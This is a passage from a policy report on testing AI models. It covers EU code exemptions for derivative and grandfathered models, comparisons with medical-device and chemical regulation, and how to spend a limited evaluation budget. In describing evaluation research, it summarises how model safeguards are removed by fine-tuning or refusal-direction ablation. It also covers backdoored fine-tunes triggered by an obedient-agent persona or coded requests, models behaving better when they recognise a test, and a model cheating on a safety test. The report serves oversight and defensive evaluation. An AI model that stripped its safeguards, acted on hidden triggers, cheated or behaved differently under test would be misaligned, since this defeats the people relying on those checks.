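These clauses make deliberate ignorance hard to defend, but someone at the AI Office still has to notice which tests are missing from the developer's justification. A short list of required comparisons would be more reliable. The list could require a developer to test both models for refusals, cheating and deception, with the tools that users will have, before claiming to know of no relevant difference. These tests take little work compared with a full assessment, and they would have caught the fine-tune in the example.

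### Chains of comparison

When each new model is compared only with the one before it, small permitted increases in capability can add up, just as small drops in refusals can over generations of derivatives. If each model scores two points higher on the hacking test than its predecessor, the score rises from 60% to 70% after five new models, and the fifth would probably fail a direct comparison with the original.

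Unnoticed differences can also build up across a chain of comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of missing a material difference, five in a row would have about a 23% chance of missing at least one.

Such a chain is possible only if an exempted model can serve as the next reference model. The code requires a reference model released since July 2025 to have completed the full assessment, but it doesn't make clear whether an exempted model meets that requirement.

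The better reading of the code is that an exempted model can become a reference only after the developer has completed the parts of the assessment it skipped, including the outside evaluation. When a model loses its exemption, the code requires the developer to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that those parts were still outstanding. This reading also fits the code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of their purpose. A developer could argue instead that an exempted model's assessment is already complete, because the exemption is part of the code and the developer has done everything the code requires.

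That would require every exempted model to be compared directly with a fully assessed one. The five models could each score up to two points above the original, but their increases couldn't accumulate. METR's template repeats the requirement for a full assessment without addressing chains of exemptions, so a company that copied the wording would copy the ambiguity too. Adding the sentence "An exempted model cannot serve as a reference model" would fix this.

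### When a reference model loses its status

If many models rely on one reference model, a mistake about that model affects them all. The code doesn't list the events that end a model's status as a reference, but its requirements suggest some. For example, a serious incident or a better test could give the developer reasonable grounds to believe that the risk was never acceptable.

The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model for each model that relied on the old one. If it can't find one for a model, it must treat that model as subject to the whole code and complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

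Six months is about 130 business days, more than six times the 20 suggested in the code for most evaluations. The extra time is reasonable if a developer has to reassess several models at once, because outside evaluators are scarce. But the developer may release a successor to a leading model well before the deadline, and could then withdraw the old model without completing the missing tests.

Even before the deadline, other parts of the code require a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw a model, as soon as it determines that the model's risk is unacceptable or soon will be. The danger during those six months comes from models whose risk is uncertain, because the comparison that justified exempting them no longer holds and nothing has replaced it yet.

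The six-month period also applies only when the reference model loses its status. The code provides no such period if the exempted model itself changes and no longer meets the conditions. METR made this explicit in the November template, which applies the company's full framework to a model that stops qualifying for any reason other than its reference model's loss of status.

### Medical devices cleared by likeness

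American regulators have long accepted a similar argument for medical devices. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can sell a new device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Most applications involve no new clinical trial. A device cleared this way can become the predicate for the next one, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product sold before the modern rules began in 1976. A manufacturer's voluntary recall of a predicate doesn't automatically undo the clearance of the devices based on it.

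The EU code is stricter about failed predecessors, since it sets a deadline for dealing with the models that relied on them. It also grants less, because an exempted AI model still needs its own Model Report and decision that the risks are acceptable. The comparison is weakest on evidence. The US regulator publishes both clearances and recalls, so researchers can check whether devices based on recalled predecessors are more likely to be recalled themselves. Under the code, developers send their justifications to the AI Office, and the disasters it aims to prevent are too rare to produce useful statistics. Similarity is also harder to judge in AI. Engineers can often predict how a small change to a metal plate will affect its strength, but a very short fine-tune can undo a model's safeguards.

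### Whether developers use the exemption

At least one developer, OpenAI, has written the exemption into its rules for six-monthly reviews. There is no well-known case of a company using it for a particular model. This is weak evidence that none has, because the justification goes into the Model Report, which the developer need not publish in full, and an exempted model doesn't need a public summary.

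Outsiders can't infer much from a lack of external testing, because the code also excuses developers that searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office receives the reports, so it is in a better position to know why a model wasn't tested externally. Each year it could publish the number of exempted models, the risks involved, and how many models relied on each reference model, without revealing any company's test results.

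Even frequent use of the exemption would do little to reduce the backlog at public hubs, because most people who upload a fine-tune already have no duties under the safety chapter.

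## Grandfathering earlier models

Grandfathering exempts a model from newer rules or tests, permanently or temporarily, because it was already in use when they appeared. The exemption doesn't require anyone to compare the model with a tested one.

Grandfathering takes three forms. A permanent exemption based on release date usually lasts until somebody changes the product. A delayed deadline gives older products more time to meet the same rules as new ones. A silent exemption arises when evaluators adopt a new test but never run it on older models.

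### Exemptions and deadlines in EU law

The AI Act has a permanent exemption and several delayed deadlines, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* sets out as amended in 2026.

| Product | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on type | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
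| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial |

Software that ranks job applicants for private employers could benefit from the permanent exemption. According to the recitals to the amendment (Council of the European Union, 2026), if a single unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, the company can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The Act's outright bans still apply.

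The amendment also expanded this exemption. The cut-off had been 2 August 2026, so companies gained 16 or 24 more months to release exempt systems. The cut-off was delayed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but the delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply.

General-purpose models get only a delay. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment rewrote the exemption for high-risk systems and added the deadline for marking AI output, but did not change the 2027 deadline for general-purpose models. Providers of older models therefore have about eight months left to comply.

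The European Commission applies the 2027 deadline to an older model throughout its lifecycle, including the provider's own later updates. A model released in July 2025 could therefore receive two years of updates before its provider has to meet the Act's duties. The Commission also doesn't require providers to retrain older models or make them unlearn material if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such case in their copyright policy and training-data summary. These exceptions don't excuse them from evaluating models with systemic risk.

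*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the later deadline covers a modified model if both it and the original were on the market before 2 August 2025, but not if both came later. If only the original was on the market before that date, the later deadline probably doesn't apply to the few modifiers whose changes are large enough to create a new model.

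### An older model as a reference

The EU code's safety chapter (Samwald et al.) also allows a model released before the code was published in July 2025 to serve as a safe reference model without a full assessment or a report to the AI Office, provided it meets the other conditions.

This clause probably had a practical purpose. No model could have completed an assessment under the code on the day it appeared, so developers would have had nothing to compare their next models with. But the clause also means that a new model can avoid outside evaluation because it resembles a model that never had a full assessment itself. If both have the same undiscovered fault, comparing them will show no difference.

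The clause has no end date, although its reach should shrink as models improve. A new model qualifies only if it doesn't score materially higher than its reference model. Today's most capable models therefore couldn't qualify by comparison with one from early 2025, but smaller models still could.

The clause also does not require the older model to remain on the market. A developer could withdraw it before August 2027 without ever assessing it and, on a literal reading, still use it as a reference. Ending the waiver on 2 August 2027, when older models must comply with the Act anyway, would close this gap.

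### Exemption by neglect

Unannounced exemptions are harder to find. Gray Swan's cheating test, for example, began with results for only 20 models. No rule excluded the many older models still in use, but they have no result unless somebody goes back and tests them.

A reporting schedule can have the same effect. Measure 7.6 of the EU code requires six-monthly report updates only for a developer's most capable models on the market. Once newer models displace an older one from that group, its scheduled updates stop, however many people still use it.

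The code also requires a developer to update its report on an old model, and to repeat the parts of the full assessment that are no longer appropriate, if better evaluation methods materially undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. But the developer might not recognise that a new method matters for an old model without trying the method on it.

### What years of use can reveal

Defenders of grandfathering can argue that there is little need to retest earlier models, because years of use would have exposed any serious fault and a model with fixed weights can't get worse. They can also argue that newer models are more dangerous, and that imposing duties after release is unfair or unenforceable. Those arguments could justify exempting earlier models even if some have faults.

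Experience using a model does provide some evidence of how it behaves. Millions of conversations cover more situations than any benchmark, and OpenAI discovered new failures in its long-running research model only when staff began using it. If a popular chatbot often gave absurd or insulting answers, its users would notice.

How much a clean record proves depends on what share of failures people report. Suppose a model has handled one million relevant requests without a reported failure. If people report every failure, and the requests are independent, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in a million. If they report only one failure in a hundred, the limit rises to about 3 in 10,000, so the model could have failed about 300 times in those million requests.

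The reporting rate for deliberate misuse may be close to zero. A fraudster has no reason to tell the developer that a model wrote a convincing email, and the victim may not know that a model was involved. When an open model runs on a home computer, the user may be the only person who ever sees what it does. Even when an incident comes to light, Samwald and colleagues warn that the relevant information is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten before the developer hears of the incident.

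Years of ordinary use are good evidence that a model has no common, visible faults, but weak evidence against rare or hidden ones, such as those that require an unusual trigger. A million requests without the trigger would have revealed nothing wrong with the models in Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment.

### Old weights with new tools

A model's test results can change even when its weights don't, because they also depend on the prompts, tools and computation available to it. In the Naptime case, better supporting software alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on a set of hacking tasks from 5% to 71%.

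An exemption based on the 5% score would have kept an outdated description of the model in place. The EU code lists extra tools and more computation as possible grounds for a new report when the developer makes the change. The code is less clear about tools built by outsiders. A developer that has changed nothing may believe its model's capabilities are also unchanged.

Fixed weights can help an attacker. Once somebody finds a prompt that defeats an open model's refusals, that prompt will keep working on every unchanged copy run in the same way. The provider of a hosted model can add a filter, but the developer of an open model can't add one to copies on other people's computers.

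Better tools won't make every old model dangerous. Many of the old models still popular on Hugging Face are small components that can't write text. Evaluators can reasonably skip testing an embedding model because of the type of model it is, without also exempting a chatbot of the same age.

### Whether newer models are more dangerous

The most capable new models can usually do more damage than their predecessors, so it makes sense to test them first. But an old model doesn't become less capable when a better one appears, and its safeguards may be weaker.

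Age is a poor guide to a model's propensities. In the comparison of nine product families, newer models behaved better in some and worse in others, so the comparison does not support a general rule that older models are safer.

Gray Swan's test is a clearer case of an older model doing badly on a new safety test. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. If Gray Swan had tested only Opus 5.5, people still using Opus 5 might have assumed that it cheated about as often.

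### Fairness and enforcement

Developers can reasonably object if a regulator punishes them for failing a test that didn't exist when they released a model. They may no longer have the training records, or the staff who understood them. But a duty to test a model that is still on sale concerns what the developer does now. A light test requires a working copy of the model, which the developer of a hosted model already has.

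Enforcement depends on who controls the weights. The European Commission says it can require a provider to recall a model from the market and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can stop serving a hosted model. It can also remove the official download of an open model, but it can't delete copies other people already have.

People can also make new derivatives from those copies long after newer models have overtaken the parent. Exempting the parent therefore leaves a gap in the evidence about models that did not exist when the exemption began. Because the copies cannot be recalled, there is reason to look for faults sooner. It would be unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for every later copy, but a new test of the parent can still warn people before they build on it.

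### The chemicals left in use in 1976

The United States has tried grandfathering on a much larger scale. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers, required a review of new industrial chemicals but let existing ones stay in use. NonToxicLab, a consumer website, gives the commonly quoted figure of roughly 62,000 existing chemicals. EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* says these went onto the official inventory without any consideration of whether they were hazardous.

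The exemption also shifted the burden of proof to EPA, which had to make a legal finding that an existing chemical would present an unreasonable risk before controlling it. A new chemical could therefore face restrictions while a similar older one stayed on sale, a problem known as "new chemical bias". An AI rule that required testing only for new models would create a similar bias, since a developer could avoid testing by continuing to offer or update an old one.

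According to Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, Congress amended the law in 2016 partly because of long-standing concerns that EPA lacked the authority to obtain information and regulate dangerous chemicals. EPA now selects high-priority chemicals, evaluates their risks and, where a risk is unreasonable, writes rules to reduce it. The law sets deadlines for the evaluations and rules.

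Progress has been slow. EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*, updated in October 2026, lists 38 chemicals. Twenty-two have a final risk evaluation, and five of those have a final rule to manage the risk. All ten chemicals whose reviews began in December 2016 now have evaluations, but only half have final rules.

Twenty-two evaluations amount to about 0.04% of the 62,000 chemicals left in use. At the average pace since 2016, a little over two a year, evaluating them all would take about 28,000 years, though that was never the aim. The priority list includes notorious substances such as asbestos and formaldehyde, so coverage weighted by harm must be higher than 0.04%. Estimating how much higher would require knowing more about the chemicals not yet evaluated.

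Legal authority and deadlines weren't enough to clear the backlog. In 2023 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that EPA had completed the first planning step for the initial ten chemicals on time but met only one of the later deadlines. EPA had also struggled to recruit and train the staff it needed. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that since October 2024, EPA hasn't ordered any companies to test chemicals.

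AI evaluators have some advantages over the EPA. They can run a light test on an old model in hours, whereas a study of a chemical's long-term effects can take years. People also stop using old models sooner than old solvents. But full assessments need scarce experts, just as chemical reviews do, and developers can build thousands of derivatives of a popular open model before anyone has assessed it. The American experience suggests that regulators should set an end date when they grant an exemption and require the developer to produce the evidence by then.

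### Retesting or retirement

Under a fixed schedule, evaluators retest models even if nobody suspects a problem. This can reveal the effects of better prompts and tools even when the developer has changed nothing. But evaluators may spend time on models that hardly anyone uses, or rush to meet a deadline. Anthropic lengthened its own testing interval because it worried about rushed testing.

Evaluators could also retest older models whenever they adopt an important new light test. They would run it on every widely used older model able to take it, then investigate those with worrying results. This would deal directly with silent exemptions, and only a few models would need full assessments.

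Retesting after an incident or a new use is more selective. An old chatbot might need no new assessment while it answers questions about opening hours, but it should get one before a company lets it issue refunds. Samwald and colleagues list material changes in use, serious incidents and near misses among the grounds for updating a model's report. The code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the update unless the trigger is the developer's own change to the model.

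Incident reports can arrive quickly. After learning of their model's involvement, developers have two days under the code to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. But a system that waits for incidents detects a problem only after somebody has suffered harm, or nearly suffered it, and somebody else has traced it to the model. It works best as an addition to scheduled light tests.

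Retiring a hosted model removes it from the coverage debt. This can be sensible when few people use the model and a tested replacement exists, but people who rely on the old model's particular behaviour lose it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after complaints. Businesses also have to check that a replacement works in their own products, and the replacement may introduce new faults.

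A provider could announce a date by which it will either retest or retire a hosted model, which gives users time to switch. Retiring an open model has less effect because people may already have copies of it or its derivatives. The developer can withdraw the official download and stop recommending the model, but it should keep the model's page online with the test results and a clear warning, because those people may still need them.

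## Dividing a fixed testing budget

Retesting old models, assessing new ones and checking derivatives all draw on the same limited money and experts. No evaluator can fully assess every version in use, so evaluators have to choose which tests to run first.

### The value of one test

A simple rule compares the harm that a test is likely to prevent with what the test costs:

value = p × H × d ÷ c

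Here p is the chance that the model is unsafe, H is the harm it would do if unsafe, d is the chance that the test finds this and changes somebody's decision, and c is the cost of the test.

Suppose a derivative has a 2% chance of being unsafe and would do $10 million of damage if it is. A $50,000 assessment has a 40% chance of finding the problem and getting the model withdrawn. Each dollar of testing then prevents 0.02 × $10,000,000 × 0.4 ÷ $50,000 = $1.60 of expected harm. If the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.2% instead, each dollar prevents only 16 cents.

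Errors of that size are likely because p is mostly guesswork. Nobody has fully assessed a random sample of public derivatives. Han and Takahashi found some large losses of safety in their audit, but they chose well-documented and varied models.

The harm is even less certain, because evaluators rarely know how much people use a model or what they do with it. Estimates of harm should also count only what the model adds. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a model adds little risk if its abilities are already easy to get elsewhere. They also warn that small increases can add up over successive releases.

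The chance that a test changes a decision depends on whether it detects the problem and whether somebody is then able and willing to act. For an open-weight model, the chance that somebody can act falls sharply on release day, because nobody can recall the copies. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. The same tests a month later could have done little more than warn people.

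The burden of testing is the easiest term to estimate, but it includes more than money. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), staff of the EU's AI Office and outside researchers also count disruption to the developer's business and the need for access to sensitive parts of a model. They would weigh this burden against the developer's size, but acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to weigh it against the information gained.

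Evaluators can still use the rule to rank models, since the ranking depends only on relative values. If they overestimate every model's harm tenfold, the order stays the same. The rule leaves out the benefit of learning that a model is safe. It also treats each model separately, although testing a parent model also provides evidence about its derivatives.

### Screening before assessment

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests that a weak model will clearly fail, then moving to harder ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. Their example is a model that might find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests they compare, gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.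 Evaluators could then use BountyBench, which is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

To see how much screening can help, suppose that a parent model has 1,000 derivatives, 20 of them unsafe, that evaluators can run 50 full assessments, and that a full assessment always detects an unsafe model.

If the evaluators choose 50 derivatives at random, they find one unsafe model on average. About 35% of the time they find none.

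Suppose that a light test of all 1,000 models uses as much of the budget as 10 full assessments. It catches 90% of the unsafe models, or 18, and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 safe ones, or 49. That makes 67 flagged models, and the evaluators have 40 full assessments left. If they choose among the flagged models at random, they find an average of 18 × 40 ÷ 67, or about 10.7, unsafe models.

| Light test | Models flagged | Unsafe models found |
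|---|---|---|
| None (50 random assessments) | – | 1.0 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 67 | 10.7 |
| Catches 30%, wrongly flags 5% | 55 | 4.4 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 20% | 214 | 3.4 |

A light test that catches only 30% of unsafe models still finds over four times as many as random choice. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, screening beats random choice as long as the test catches more than about 6% of unsafe models. But 14 of the 20 unsafe models would pass a test that catches 30%, and the result might falsely reassure their users.

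The 30% case is realistic. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent that looked for deliberately corrupted fine-tunes. When the agent could only run a standard set of harmful requests, it caught 29.4% of the corrupted fine-tunes at a 5% false-alarm rate.

False alarms can be as harmful as missed models. A test that catches 90% of unsafe models but wrongly flags 20% of safe ones leads to fewer discoveries than a test that catches 30% and wrongly flags 5%, because evaluators using the first test spend most of their assessments on safe models.

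### Choosing by use

These totals count all unsafe models equally, but one with a million users can do far more harm than one with ten. Suppose the 50 most-used derivatives account for 80% of use and are as likely to be unsafe as the rest. Assessing those 50 still finds only one unsafe model on average, but it prevents 80% of the expected harm if harm is proportional to use and people stop using every model that fails.

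Screening with the better light test finds on average 10.7 of the 20 unsafe models, which prevents about 54% of the harm if the evaluators ignore use. Choosing the 50 most-used derivatives therefore prevents more harm if they account for more than 54% of use, or more than 22% when compared with the weaker light test. Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated enough to make such shares plausible, although they are a poor measure of use.

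Combining the two is better still. The evaluators can screen every model and then assess the 40 most-used of the 67 flagged. If those 40 account for nearly all the use of the flagged models, this prevents almost 90% of the expected harm.

How much priority a flagged model deserves depends on the quality of the light test. With the better test, 27% of flagged models and 0.2% of unflagged models are unsafe, so an unflagged model would need about 125 times the potential harm of a flagged one to be assessed first. With the weaker test, those figures are 11% and 1.5%, so an unflagged model would need only seven times the potential harm.

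Ranking by use still works badly for dangers that need only one user, such as help with making a weapon.

### Random samples within a family

Random testing finds few unsafe models, but it can show how common they might be. If a share r of a large family is unsafe, the chance that n random assessments find none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

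r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 assessments, r is about 5.8%, so a family of 1,000 could contain nearly 60 unsafe models even though all 50 in the sample passed. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean assessments. If the assessments recognise only 80% of unsafe models, the limit after 50 clean assessments rises to about 7%.

The evaluators must choose the sample at random from a complete list that includes derivatives with no recorded parent. Testing the best-documented derivatives instead would over-represent careful developers. It also makes sense to sample different kinds of derivative separately, because fifty clean results from a sample of mostly quantized copies would provide little evidence about the fine-tunes.

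If the evaluators instead choose models with probability proportional to use, the same formula gives an upper limit on the share of use that involves unsafe models. A regulator may care more about that share than about the number of unsafe models.

### Checking the screening rule

Evaluators who assess only flagged models can't tell how many unsafe ones the light test missed. If they assess 40 of the 67 flagged models and find 11 unsafe, they can estimate that about 18 of the 67 are unsafe. The 933 unflagged models might include two unsafe ones or 50, and assessing more flagged models won't show how many.

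Part of the budget therefore has to go to randomly chosen models that the screen did not flag. Reserving 10 of the 40 assessments for these models reduces the expected number of unsafe models found from 10.7 to about 8.1. One round of 10 provides little evidence, since even if all of them pass, up to about 26% of the unflagged models could be unsafe.

The results become useful if evaluators combine them over many similar rounds. After 20 rounds, they would have assessed 200 unflagged models. They would expect to find about three unsafe ones if the light test catches 30% of unsafe models, but fewer than one if it catches 90%.

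Evaluators can check for known problems faster by running the light test on 50 models they know to be unsafe, perhaps because they made them so. The better test should catch about 45 and the weaker one about 15. At the prices in the example, this check costs half as much as one full assessment. But it measures only how well the test detects faults that somebody thought to include. Random full assessments can reveal other faults, and because they are random, people who learn to pass the light test can't be sure of avoiding one.

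### Testing a family at its worst

Evaluators can sometimes set an upper limit on a whole family's dangerous capabilities by testing the most capable version with the fewest safeguards.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software for such tests, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI. The software removes a model's safeguards and measures what changes. One method fine-tunes the model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The other finds the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and removes it from the weights, which is roughly the reverse of Han and Takahashi's repair patch for a model family.

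The toolkit then multiplies two scores. The first is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that the model answers correctly. The second is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. For example, a model that answers 70% correctly and complies with 10% scores 0.07. If removing its safeguards changes these figures to 68% and 95%, the score rises to about 0.65. The difference, about 0.58, is the "safety gap".

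This measure is rough because each question has four options, so a model that guesses every answer and never refuses would score about 0.25 without knowing anything useful. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted a set of realistic dangerous tasks with expert answers, but they knew of none, and publishing one could be dangerous.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The gap between the public versions and those with safeguards removed widened as the models got larger, because larger models knew more and complied just as readily without safeguards. A test of the public version therefore understates the danger most for the largest models. The researchers found no published evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight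 AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their evaluation criteria, and most met none.

The limit holds only if the testers try as hard as the people who later modify the model will. FAR.AI's summary of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), warns that the researchers' small datasets may not bring out all of a model's dangerous capabilities. Removing refusals also reveals only what a model already knows, and specialised training can teach a derivative more.

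OpenAI tried to allow for this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology and another at hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The biology version trained on tasks related to creating threats and could browse the web, while the hacking version trained on security puzzles that it had to solve as an agent. Both performed worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" threshold in the two areas. This result helped OpenAI decide to release the model.

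That is a much better upper limit than a test of the public version. A specialised derivative could still exceed it, for example if its maker has better data or more computation than the original testers, or merges it with a stronger model. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in training data, methods, design or tools. Evaluators should assess such derivatives separately instead of relying on the family's limit.

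Worst-case testing is still worthwhile for a large family. If the evaluators in the example use three of their 40 assessments on worst-case versions of the parent, they expect to find 9.9 unsafe derivatives instead of 10.7. In return, they learn roughly what most of the 1,000 derivatives could do if misused, but not how they behave in ordinary use.

### Shorter light tests

The work on small benchmarks in 2024, such as tinyBenchmarks, mostly concerned capability. Researchers have since applied similar methods to safety, using item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates the chance that a model answers question j safely:

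P = σ(aⱼ × (θ − bⱼ))

σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Ho and colleagues' capability index. θ is the model's overall tendency to answer safely, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The information gained from a question is

aⱼ² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information about a model's ability, θ, when the model is equally likely to pass or fail it. If two questions separate models equally sharply, one that a model has a 50% chance of passing provides about 13 times as much information as one it has a 98% chance of passing. An adaptive test therefore uses the most informative question for the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats.

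Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks. They aimed for a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full results, where 1 means an identical order. Wherever they could reach it, adaptive testing cut the number of questions by at least 80%. The largest cut was 99.9%, from 5,694 questions to about six. Fixed sets of questions, which are simpler to use because every model gets the same ones, cut the number by between 80% and 99.8%.

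Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used 192 models and eight benchmarks. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. This advantage shrank in longer tests. At 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks, so an evaluator who can ask that many may not need the more complicated adaptive method.

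The researchers also found that one safety score isn't enough. Three separate factors accounted for 77% of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones.

In the running example, cutting the cost of the light test by 97% would free enough money for almost ten more full assessments. The evaluators would then find about 13.3 unsafe models instead of 10.7, provided that the shorter test was just as accurate, which is a big assumption. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a short test can reproduce a benchmark's results without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Ten questions that separate ordinary models well might also miss a derivative with one unusual fault.

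The same statistics can help detect a model that behaves better because it recognises a test. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones produces an unlikely pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious on some questions and caught at least 80% of these cases, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught only 35% of models that were extra cautious throughout, but caught more when they also compared each model with its own earlier results. A model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

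Other methods save money by choosing which models to compare. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) chose both the pairs of models and the prompts as results came in, and ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) also examines choosing which model to test next instead of giving every model the same questions. For a screen, it makes sense to use most of the extra questions on models close to the cut-off, since a few more answers won't change the decision about a model far from it.

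Evaluators can also choose test inputs for a derivative by comparing it with its parent. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) looks for inputs on which a fine-tuned model and its parent behave differently, because the fine-tuned model is more likely to be wrong there. Across 68 fine-tuned image classifiers, this method was 28% to 56% better at finding errors than the methods that most often came second. The paper doesn't show that it works for chatbots, but the idea suits them, because if a parent and its derivative give the same answer to a harmful request, the parent's test result also applies to the derivative.

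### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues wanted to detect harmful fine-tunes before anyone could use them. They gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight corrupted fine-tunes and five harmless ones, 20 times each with every set of tools.

Several of the corrupted models looked safe on ordinary tests. One gave harmful answers mainly when instructed to act as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Others had learned a code and gave harmful answers only to coded requests. The agent could work out the instructions or the code by reading the training data, then use them to question the model.

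| What the agent could use | Corrupted fine-tunes caught, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% |
| Both models and the training data | 20.3% |
| All tools, including tailored tests | 56.2% |

If a light test performed like the agent with all its tools, it would flag about 21 of the 1,000 derivatives in the running example, 11 of them unsafe. The evaluators could assess all 21 and have money left over. They would find slightly more unsafe models than with the test that catches 90%, because this test would raise far fewer false alarms.

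The 1% rate is uncertain because it corresponds to one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Some alarms also had a basis, since harmless training can weaken refusals and a persistent agent can get harmful answers from many ordinary models. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, so a newer one might do better.

An audit with access to both models and the training data cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average. Ten such audits, reviewed by another agent, caught 49.4% of the corrupted models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. This would still cost far less than the fine-tuning. The main obstacle is access to the training data, which fine-tuning services have but public hubs often lack.

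### Shared tools

People who fine-tune models can save time and make their results easier to compare by using the same testing software. Even researchers' results have been hard to compare. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 methods for keeping models safe during fine-tuning and found that the developers of more than 60% of them had used a combination of datasets that nobody else had.

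SafeTune, released in September 2026, combines seven refusal benchmarks with methods for repairing a model that does badly on them. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used it on 16 models they had fine-tuned on harmless data, and 15 of them refused fewer harmful requests than before. Training on code lowered one model's refusal rate by 64.5 points and another's by 0.3, so the subject of the training data wasn't enough to predict the effect. One model fine-tuned on medical data had a refusal rate of 79.5% on one benchmark and 22.1% on another. Each result comes from a single training run, and a low score on one benchmark may partly reflect how it counts refusals.

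A general test can also miss faults in the work a model is meant to do. The researchers fine-tuned one model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But the share of its answers to discriminatory lending prompts that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A bank would have needed its own lending test to discover that the original model had this problem and that fine-tuning made it worse.

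Shared tools work best if they make it easy to add specialised tests. If everyone relies on the same seven benchmarks, they may all miss the same faults.

### Who should pay

Whoever already has the relevant information can run tests with the fewest resources, but may have little reason to do so. Tse and colleagues divide the testing among developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and businesses that deploy models. They say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

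The original developer should pay for worst-case tests of the family. It has the expertise and computing power, profits from the model's popularity, and is the only party that can still withhold the weights. Some people object that this could discourage open releases, which benefit researchers and small companies. Tse and colleagues would limit the burden by requiring the most thorough tests only for models that surpass the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for models well below them. Because the developer benefits from a good result, outsiders should be able to check its work.

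Seth and colleagues argue that whoever modifies a model is in the best position to test the change, because that person has the modified model and knows how it was made. A $1 audit is a reasonable addition to a $120 fine-tune, even for a hobbyist, but a full assessment is not. People who deliberately make uncensored models also have no reason to report that they succeeded.

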